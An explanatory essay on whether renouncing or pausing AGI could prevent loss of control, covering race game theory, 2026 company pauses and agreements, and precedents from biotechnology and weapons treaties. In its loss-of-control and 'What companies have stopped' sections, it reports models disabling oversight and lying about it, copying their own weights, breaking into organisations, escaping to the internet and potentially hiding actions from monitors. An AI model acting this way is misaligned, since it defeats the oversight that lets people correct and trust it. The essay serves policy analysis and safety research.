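# Could giving up AGI prevent loss of control, and would enforcing the ban be a catastrophe of its own?

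## What does it mean to renounce AGI, and what is that supposed to prevent?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs at human level across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that substantially exceeds humans at all of them. Renunciation, which older texts call relinquishment, is a decision not to build AGI or superintelligence, for a time or for good. Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are openly trying to build such systems, so renunciation would mean stopping work that is well under way. Its advocates support it mainly because they expect humans to lose control of these systems. Critics reply that a ban would fail, or that the force needed to uphold it would itself be a disaster.

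Much of the argument depends on two inputs to AI development, training compute and algorithmic progress. Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which a government can in principle find and count. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach a given capability with less training compute. It consists largely of ideas, which are much harder to count than chips. It also makes any limit on compute less effective over time, because a model trained under the same cap a few years later will probably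 be more capable.

### Losing control

Loss of control here means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and humans cannot regain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, also counts cases where regaining control is possible but extremely costly. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) points out that, on the loosest definition, a chatbot that gets round one of its guardrails qualifies. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, sort the scenarios in the literature by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" causes some harm and is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control is permanent and as bad as human extinction. People who want to renounce AGI mostly have the strict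 kind in mind.

Their reasoning starts from the fact that developers don't write a modern model's goals in code. Training adjusts billions of numerical weights until the outputs score well, and the goals that emerge are sometimes wrong. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Developers cannot reliably find such an error by inspecting the weights, or fix it by editing them. The error is harmless in a game, but almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, so a capable system with a wrong goal would tend to gather resources and resist correction (theorists call this instrumental convergence). Engineers usually learn from failures, but Scher and colleagues expect the hardest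 problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from the first serious failure.

Experiments have so far confirmed little of the theoretical argument for loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that would make loss of control possible, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three of the authors separately scored each study on whether it measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole property, and carried over to real use. They judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the outcome. Deception had the broadest support, the two studies of self-replication had conflicting results, and no study scored high on carrying over to real use.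 The review covers models released up to mid-2025, so it omits the newest ones, and its authors say that it does not refute the theoretical argument.

Some experts think AI could plausibly cause human extinction. Others think it will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

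The behaviour that worries the first group has appeared in rudimentary form in laboratories. Some models, told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one study, a model copied what researchers presented as its own code and weights to new servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which draws on evidence published before December 2025, adds that models behaving this way typically fail in basic ways or get caught, and that they do not show such abilities consistently in deployment. To escape control permanently, a system would have to combine several of these abilities over long periods in the real world, which the report judged to be beyond the systems of the time.

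### Four policies under one name

"Stopping AGI" can mean at least four policies, and an argument against one of them often leaves the others untouched.

Permanent renunciation sets no date or condition for resuming, and almost no current proposal goes that far. Most campaigners now ask for a conditional pause. The statement that tens of thousands of people signed in late 2025, for example, called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely, and strong public support. The difference between a conditional pause and permanent renunciation may matter less in practice than it seems. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that favours a global halt, warns that reaching the necessary understanding could take decades. Inspectors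 would have to enforce such a pause for as long as many treaties last, and it would become permanent if nobody ever agreed that the condition had been met.

Under pacing, developers slow their work towards AGI rather than renounce it, so that testing, safety research and law have a chance to keep up. This reduces the danger only if people use the extra time well and a few more months or years are enough to solve the problem.

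Under a single controller, only one state, coalition or institution may develop or operate the most advanced AI, and everyone else renounces it, willingly or otherwise. The MIRI agenda describes a version in which the US government races ahead and then establishes control over AI development worldwide. This could end the race between developers, but only after one had won, and the winner could still lose control of its own system. The agenda rates the risk of loss of control as high for such a project and low for a coordinated halt. Both ratings are judgements by people who favour the halt, and nobody has measured either risk.

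Each policy also comes in a voluntary and an enforced form.

| | Voluntary | Enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent renunciation | Researchers and companies refuse for good to work towards AGI | Law forbids AGI with no end date, and inspectors look for violators everywhere |
| Conditional pause | Developers stop together until they agree that a safety condition holds | States halt development, verify one another's compliance and act against those who stay outside |
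| Pacing | Developers agree to train or release models more slowly | Regulators license each step, or rival states slow one another by threatening sabotage |
| Single controller | Rivals merge their work into one joint project | One state or coalition gets ahead and prevents others from following |

An enforced ban here means a renunciation backed by law, inspection and penalties, including against those who never agreed to it. Most of the difficulty comes from applying the ban to them. A treaty is voluntary for the states that sign it, but it is enforced on a country that refused or a citizen who was never asked. The MIRI draft treaty, which Scher and colleagues built around the United States and China, therefore counts as an enforced ban, though both powers would have to choose it.

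### From Joy's essay to hardware limits

The best-known early case for relinquishment is "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay in Wired (2000) by Bill Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems. Joy expected human-level computing power by about 2030. He worried about intelligent robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three could produce things that copy themselves, and because knowledge alone, without uranium or plutonium, might be enough to do enormous harm. He rejected the alternatives. Emigrating into space would leave most people behind and might take the problem along, and defensive shields would be about as dangerous as the things they guarded against. "The only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment," he wrote, by which he meant giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

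Joy understood the difficulties of relinquishment better than his reputation suggests. He argued that nuclear technology in 1945 divided fairly well into civilian and military uses, and that radioactivity was easy to measure. The new technologies, by contrast, were entirely commercial and dual-use, meaning that they were valuable in civilian life but also dangerous. Checking that nobody was pursuing the forbidden parts would require a regime like the one for biological weapons, but on a scale never tried, with inspections of private companies and computer networks. He expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy and freedom, but still thought the verification problem could be solved. He also feared an arms race, which would be very hard to end once it had begun. *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply published the following month, dismissed his thoughts on relinquishment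 as unrealistic.

Fifteen years later, that was close to the standard view among people who studied the risk. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed the proposed responses, from doing nothing to uploading human minds, and gave relinquishment a short section. They found that most writers rejected it in any broad form. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, for example, would accept only "fine-grained relinquishment", a ban on particular dangerous aspects of a technology while general work on it continues.

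The survey divides the remaining proposals into two kinds. The first would outlaw AGI itself, permanently or until society has worked out how to live with it. The survey cites the sociologist James Hughes, who objected that a ban only moves the technology to other countries, and that there is no clear line between safe and dangerous AGI research. The second would restrict hardware. Anthony Berglas, who expected computers to match the human brain very soon, proposed to outlaw the production of more powerful processors, reduce the power of new ones and destroy existing ones. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued that a limit might work because progress in chips depends on a small number of expensive, centralised factories, which regulators can find and nobody could build in secret.

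Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that relinquishment was not viable. They knew of no case in which people had permanently given up a general, multi-use technology like AGI, and saw no theoretical reason to expect that to change. In a footnote, they report that Berglas no longer believed anyone could effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent AGI. They don't give his reasons, so this one change of mind is weak evidence about hardware limits. Their own conclusion is about permanent renunciation; they generally supported regulation and thought an AGI arms race would be one of the worst possible outcomes. Despite Berglas's doubts, the MIRI draft treaty still relies on the concentration of chip production that Branwen observed.

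### Two claims to test

Sotala and Yampolskiy also point out in their survey that AGI regulation has to work everywhere, because a single country that stays out might be enough to cause the catastrophe. Making it work everywhere might take mass surveillance, which they thought ethically problematic and politically unlikely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called the general form of this worry the vulnerable world hypothesis.

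The first is that restraint fails when it binds only those who agree to it, or when nobody can check whether they comply. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that a deal between the two countries without enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. They want a global ban, and short estimates help their case for enforcement. Many opponents of a ban also believe that weak restraint fails, and conclude that nobody should try.

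The second claim is that restraint strong enough to work would itself be catastrophic. Inspection could grow into a police state, and trying to stop a country that refuses to comply could start a war. A small group could also gain permanent power to decide who may build what. At worst, this would become stable totalitarianism, meaning total political control that has removed the usual causes of its own collapse. Advocates concede part of this. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would open some paths to authoritarian rule, but they think the present course opens more. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives the halt it prefers a middling score for the risk of locking in a bad regime.

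If both claims are true, renouncing AGI only exchanges one danger for another. But both are matters of degree. The first is false if some restraint short of a police state can last long enough to be useful, which depends heavily on how much hardware AGI requires and how quickly that requirement falls. The second is true only if the harm from enforcement would be not just serious but comparable, in likelihood and permanence, to the loss of control the ban is meant to prevent.

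## Would companies and states stop of their own accord?

A developer that gives up AGI leaves its rivals' projects running, and if one of them loses control of its system, the developer suffers along with everyone else. In the tenth essay (2026) of his series on solving the alignment problem, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, describes two ways a developer can hold back alone. A developer that is ahead can "burn a lead" by slowing down, using its head start for safety work and speeding up again before anyone overtakes it. Or it can drop out of the race and accept that it will fall behind.

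A cautious company can use up its lead by slowing down, or it can drop out of the race. It can do either without anyone's consent, and neither gives anyone power over what others may build. But a company can slow down only for as long as its lead lasts, and it has to race to get a lead in the first place. Dropping out frees staff and computing power for safety research that everyone can use, and may slightly ease the pressure on rivals, but the danger then depends on whoever stays in.

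### Why racers cut corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a small mathematical model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a given level of skill and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it finishes first. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest score for skill minus safety wins. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. Here *e* is enmity. At 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

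In a race between two teams that know each other's skill, the leader is ahead by *d* and chooses a safety level *s*. The follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − *d*. It does better by overtaking than by letting the leader win if *s* − *d* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams, or equivalently if *s* > *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most *d*/*e* without giving the follower a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and total enmity (*e* = 1), safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 60%, and if it falls to 0.2, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

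The model's main result is that more teams and more enmity between them can each make disaster more likely, especially when cutting corners matters more than skill for winning. More surprisingly, knowing one another's capabilities also adds to the danger, because two teams that can see they are nearly level will both cut safety to almost nothing. However, the model leaves out agreements. Its teams choose how carefully to race, but none can offer to stop if the others do.

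### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players would gain from cooperating but each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks this can make the situation look harder than it is. In his example, two countries could build superintelligence. If country A builds it and country B does not, A expects a 50% chance of extinction, and otherwise a world order led by A. If B builds it first, A expects a 60% chance of extinction, and otherwise an order led by B. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10% and the order that follows is somewhere between these two.

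Carlsmith doesn't put values on these world orders, so a payoff table needs assumptions. Suppose A values its own victory at 100, B's victory at 50, the order in between at 75 and extinction at 0, and B has the same values with the roles reversed. If both rush, each has an even chance of finishing first.

| Extinction risk and payoff, as A sees them | B holds back | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 10% risk, payoff 67.5 | 60% risk, payoff 20 |
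| **A rushes** | 50% risk, payoff 50 | 55% risk, payoff 35 |

If B rushes, A should rush too, because 35 is better than 20. But if B holds back, A does better by holding back as well. So two outcomes are stable, both countries holding back or both rushing, because in each case neither country gains by changing course alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone.

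On these numbers, A should hold back if it is at least 46% confident that B will. The threshold rises to 76% if A likes B less, and values a world led by B at 25 instead of 50 and the order in between at 62.5. If A thinks a world led by B is no better than extinction, rushing is its best choice whatever B does, even though both would still prefer mutual restraint. The game is then a true prisoner's dilemma, although the extinction risks haven't changed. Enmity is decisive here, much as it is in *Racing to the Precipice*.

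The incentives can also favor restraint more strongly than in a stag hunt. In the table, only the first superintelligence matters, but Carlsmith points out that a second project may add its own danger. If the two projects fail independently and either failure is fatal, the chance that both succeed is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. A's payoff when both rush drops to 15, which is less than the 20 it gets by holding back, so mutual restraint is the only stable outcome.

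All this assumes that both countries believe in the danger. If one does not, that is enough to start a race. Suppose B's leaders think the risk of extinction is zero. They value rushing alone at 100 and mutual restraint at 75, so they rush if A holds back. They also rush if A rushes, because otherwise A wins. An agreement offers them nothing, because they also expect 75 on average from an open race, and they expect it sooner. A's leaders can foresee this, so they rush too, although they put the risk of extinction at 55%.

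B's leaders also don't have to dismiss the risk completely to break the agreement. With the other numbers unchanged, rushing against a restrained rival is the better choice for anyone who puts the risk of doing so below 32.5%. A leader could believe that rushing carries a 30% chance of human extinction and still do it. Carlsmith argues that governments shouldn't assume they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because in a stag hunt a country that treats its rival's defection as certain helps to bring it about. He does not claim that the real game favours slowing down without enforcement.

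### What companies have promised

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer stopped. The institute had asked them all to stop together, but offered companies no way to know whether the others had stopped.

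Anthropic's own promises have since become more conditional. In February 2026 it removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets its safety rules, a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In Carlsmith's terms, Anthropic kept the option of burning a lead but withdrew the promise to drop out. In June it wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, and promised research into the systems that a credible pause would need. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, says the June pledge applied only if every rival did the same, and so would never have to be kept. In a stag hunt, though, a conditional offer is sensible, and it is worth little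 only while nobody can tell whether the condition holds.

High-ranking employees of several leading companies described the same trap in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026. As Huamani reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The letter did not itself stop any development, but in it they asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, in which AI systems build their successors.

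### What companies have stopped

In the summer of 2026, two companies paused some work after their own AI systems had broken into other organisations. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then took a two-week pause from the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests. It halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

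OpenAI stopped again in September, this time pausing all training of its most capable models, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the break at 11 days. During the pause, the company moved training into the offline environments described in its *Securing our frontier model training environment* and had teams of agents try to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed. Two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, reported in October that an earlier pilot review had also found weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the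 reviewers that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

These pauses show that a frontier developer can stop at short notice and survive. They are weak evidence that one would give up AGI, because in each case the company had an obvious interest in fixing a security failure and resumed work within weeks.

Anthropic's next delay is a better test, because no incident prompted it. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. Anthropic wanted at least six more weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that Amodei will extend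 the delay if he is not satisfied by January. Smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), while Anthropic moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and began to move more than 100 others.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one, and that the company alone decides when the work is good enough. New versions of its models also went on sale on 9 November. Tech Trenches concedes that the delay was probably real, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its share prospectus in October, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

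Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a substantial share of any lead. But it is small compared with the speed of development. METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. If that is right, Anthropic could halve its pace and still improve its models about as fast as it did in late 2025.

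### Can rivals agree to slow down together?

Amodei first called for a general slowdown on 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he proposed that companies give independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He did not ask anyone to halt training. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

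Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued, arguing that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down together, which would leave customers with less for their money. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. Competition law allows that, but it does little good, and the law may forbid the agreement that would make slowing down worthwhile. Amodei had anticipated this problem and asked the government to mediate talks on such an agreement "or at least enable" them.

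On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's name for AI in general). The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and none of these measures requires a company to stop or slow its training. Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. But *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios report reprinted by Ya Libnan, found on 2 December that there were still "no new laws, no real enforcement", eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

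By then the companies themselves were asking for binding rules. In his second essay, Amodei proposed a law that would let the government block training or releases, and would require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote. Anthropic will wait 14 days as a voluntary first step, though it exempts safety work and decides for itself what counts as safety work. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed humans, with developers proving their safeguards before they cross each threshold.

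Critics doubt the motives behind these proposals. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", since large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and start-ups can't. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it proposed to slow everyone down. He wants regulation too, but doesn't want the industry to police itself. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects to Anthropic's strategy of leading the field so that others copy its safety practices. Racing to the front also gives rivals a reason to race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, too, a team with a lead can take more care over safety, but every team that competes for the lead adds to the danger.

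Even a perfect agreement between American companies would give them only limited time. Amodei wrote in September that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it well. He also says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If both figures are right, using up the whole American lead would usually gain at most one year, the shorter of his two periods. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years and would therefore probably require an agreement with China. Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours such an agreement.

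### What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments set up a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the Chinese State Council calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

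Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) includes both his account and that of the Chinese state news agency, which reported that Xi said the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) claims that they also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but it does not describe the terms, and the other accounts of the meeting do not mention such an agreement.

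None of this limits what either country may build. The incident channel reduces the chance that one side mistakes an accident for an attack, and the military principle governs how armies use AI. *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (The Daily Jagran, 2026) reports that on the day of the meeting, Trump told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. The American government had just tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China. Smaller states have made stronger statements. Aguirre (2026), in a statement for the Future of Life Institute, records that 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted a declaration in September that AI must stay under human control.

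### The sceptics' case, and the answer to it

The Internet Governance Project (2026), a policy research group that opposes a pause, argues that a moratorium would fail because the main powers don't trust one another enough to stop and won't open advanced hardware and software to foreign inspectors. In its view, each also has a strong incentive to cheat, because it expects military and commercial gains from leading, and nobody could force a large state to comply if inspectors caught it cheating. The group thinks verification research of the kind Anthropic has promised doesn't address the real obstacle. When it tried to promote a neutral body for attributing cyberattacks, it found that people knew what needed to be done but couldn't get rival states to commit to it.

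Muhammad Amir, a researcher at Deakin University, makes a similar argument against the most modest proposal, a conditional slowdown among the few actors at the frontier. He writes in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* that inspectors can't examine a model the way they can examine a centrifuge, and that a model's ingredients are spread across the world economy. Under a freeze, he argues, each state has to give up an advantage today without proof that its rivals are doing the same, so the freeze collapses as soon as one side suspects the other. He would settle for restraints that benefit whoever adopts them, whatever rivals do, such as human authorisation of lethal force and direct lines for crises. The Shenzhen and September agreements are almost exactly what he recommends.

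Supporters of a pause can accept much of this, but a stag hunt requires less trust than Amir supposes. In Carlsmith's example, a country that believes in the danger gains nothing by cheating on a rival that is holding back, so inspectors only have to make it confident enough that the rival is holding back. With the payoffs above, the confidence required was between 46% and 76%. Like the MIRI draft treaty, Carlsmith looks to the concentrated chip supply for leverage. He also argues that a pause can be useful without being permanent or airtight, if researchers use the time. As evidence that states might make the effort, he borrows Yudkowsky and Soares's example of the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about six trillion of today's dollars once they believed the threat was real.

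Neither the American nor the Chinese government has yet shown that it sees the AI race as a stag hunt, in which each side would rather stop if the other did too. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, reports that Trump answered Amodei's September essay with "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb Chinese development and preserve American dominance. There is some basis for that charge, since Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China while asking it to cooperate on safety. Amodei doesn't see the race as a stag hunt either. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks developers can make the risks very small without one.

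Lifland proposes that the United States move first by pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. For a while, this would put the United States in the worst cell of the table, holding back while its rival rushes. A lead of six to twelve months makes that tolerable, but not for long, and nobody can know beforehand whether Chinese leaders would treat the pause as an offer to negotiate or as an opportunity to catch up.

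## Have scientists and states given up other dual-use technologies?

Sotala and Yampolskiy knew of no case of people permanently giving up a general, multi-use technology. But people have given up narrower ones, and some of those bans have lasted for decades between states that distrusted each other. Outside nuclear technology, most of the useful cases come from biology, medicine and chemistry.

Matthew Barnett, who argued in 2023 against an indefinite AI pause, divides past moratoria into those that ended quickly and those that became indefinite bans. He counts the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA research and the 2014 pause on gain-of-function research among the short ones, and the bans on human cloning and human germline editing among the indefinite ones.

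### Two pauses that ended

In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg was working with genes from a tumour virus, and a colleague worried that they might get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. In July 1974 Berg and several other scientists published a letter about recombinant DNA, which researchers make by joining genes from different organisms. They asked everyone to halt only the riskiest work until an international conference could assess the danger. Time's *Doomsday* describes that work as experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. No law backed the request. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, all of them complied.

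The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and most of the scientists agreed to resume the research under strict rules. Scher and colleagues note that the scientists also agreed to prohibit a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. In July 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, issued guidelines that matched precautions to risk. The most dangerous permitted work required airlocks and a shower on the way out. For some experiments, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Legislators proposed binding controls but passed none. The NIH could enforce its guidelines without them by withdrawing funding from anyone who broke the rules.

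*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses Asilomar to argue that strict controls need not hold back science. It cites Berg's later observation that 33 years of experiments had produced no reported incident. Good precautions would explain that record, but the danger may also have been small to begin with, as many scientists had expected.

The participants also had their own reasons to reach a deal. Lawyers at the meeting warned them that if they didn't regulate themselves, less sympathetic outsiders would (Michigan Public, 2025). A pending patent on the technique could also make its inventors very rich, and one of the organisers knew about it and kept quiet. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), he feared people would think the researchers wanted safety rules only to end the moratorium and profit. The organisers also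 kept military uses off the agenda, which the historian Susan Wright and the biologist Matthew Cobb both criticise in Biosafety Now's *Spineless again*.

The gain-of-function research that worries biosecurity experts makes a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly in order to study it. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding such experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, and asked privately funded researchers to stop as well. It lifted the pause in December 2017, once it had a procedure for reviewing proposals. The pause was binding only on federally funded research, so laboratories abroad could continue with other funding. People still argue about whether anyone evaded it. Critics say it should have covered US-funded coronavirus experiments in Wuhan, which the NIH had judged to be outside its terms. Such disputes are hard to settle when nobody has defined precisely what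 is forbidden.

### Two bans with no end in sight

After scientists in Edinburgh cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning research, and many other governments took similar steps. Technology writers thought these restrictions were futile. Karpf's *The myth of technological inevitability* collects their predictions from Wired, whose February 2001 cover announced that someone would clone a human within 12 months. Nearly three decades after Dolly, nobody has produced a verified human clone, even though the United States still has no federal law against human cloning.

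Karpf attributes this to how research works. Cloning Dolly took 277 attempts, so a rogue scientist would have needed a team, a laboratory and years of money. Everyone on the team would have had to deceive their university's ethics board and risk their careers for a project that would probably fail. Karpf adds that private investors rarely pay for basic science this uncertain. In his view, governments didn't need to watch every laboratory because withdrawing public money and respectability was enough.

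Germline editing changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm, so later generations inherit the change. Many countries forbid it in people, and the scientific community broadly opposes it. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred regulators from considering applications to try it, through a clause it has repeatedly renewed in annual spending laws.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The case shows that one determined scientist can break a ban, and that a state can punish him severely enough to discourage others. But He Jiankui had registered his trial and recorded videos to publicise it, and a scientist who kept the work secret would have been harder to catch.

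Barnett's two classes fit these four cases only roughly. The gain-of-function pause ended in 2017, but President Trump ordered a new one in May 2025, so a short moratorium can be reimposed after it ends. The cloning ban is effectively indefinite, but in the United States it depends on funding rules and professional norms more than on law.

How long a ban lasts seems to depend more on the kind of objection behind it than on its original terms. In 1974 scientists wanted to know whether modified bacteria were dangerous, and they could learn that from laboratory experience. Many people object to cloning on moral grounds, and no experiment will remove that objection. Formal treaties are no easier to end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examined a range of arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none sets criteria for ending the agreement as a whole. They mostly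 cover withdrawal by individual states.

Barnett expects an AI pause to become indefinite. He doubts that developers could prove a system safe within decades, because an AI might hide its intentions even under close examination. Whether he is right depends largely on how governments word the condition for lifting the pause. A pause that ends when a system passes specified tests is closer to the 1974 moratorium than one that lasts until nobody has any doubts.

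### Treaties with and without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 one of its facilities accidentally released anthrax spores, killing 66 people by the Hoover Institution's count. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the programme existed until 1992. Soviet scientists also used genetic engineering to develop weapons, a subject the organisers of Asilomar had kept off the agenda.

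The treaty still offers no reliable way to settle suspicions. In 2019 American defence officials confronted their Chinese counterparts about experiments with marine neurotoxins in military laboratories, according to Portside's *50-Year-Old Bioweapons Treaty Is Dangerously Flawed, Researchers Say*. Negotiators had spent years drafting an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly because it feared that inspections would expose its commercial and defence secrets and doubted that they would catch cheats. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* mentions the treaty as a comparison for a global AI halt, but calls all such analogies imperfect.

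The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is much stricter. Members must declare their stockpiles and relevant factories, and an international body in The Hague sends inspectors to check them. By July 2023, those inspectors had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 70,000 tonnes in all. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Hunt cites the treaty's ratification by 98% of the world's nations as evidence that states can agree on contentious matters.

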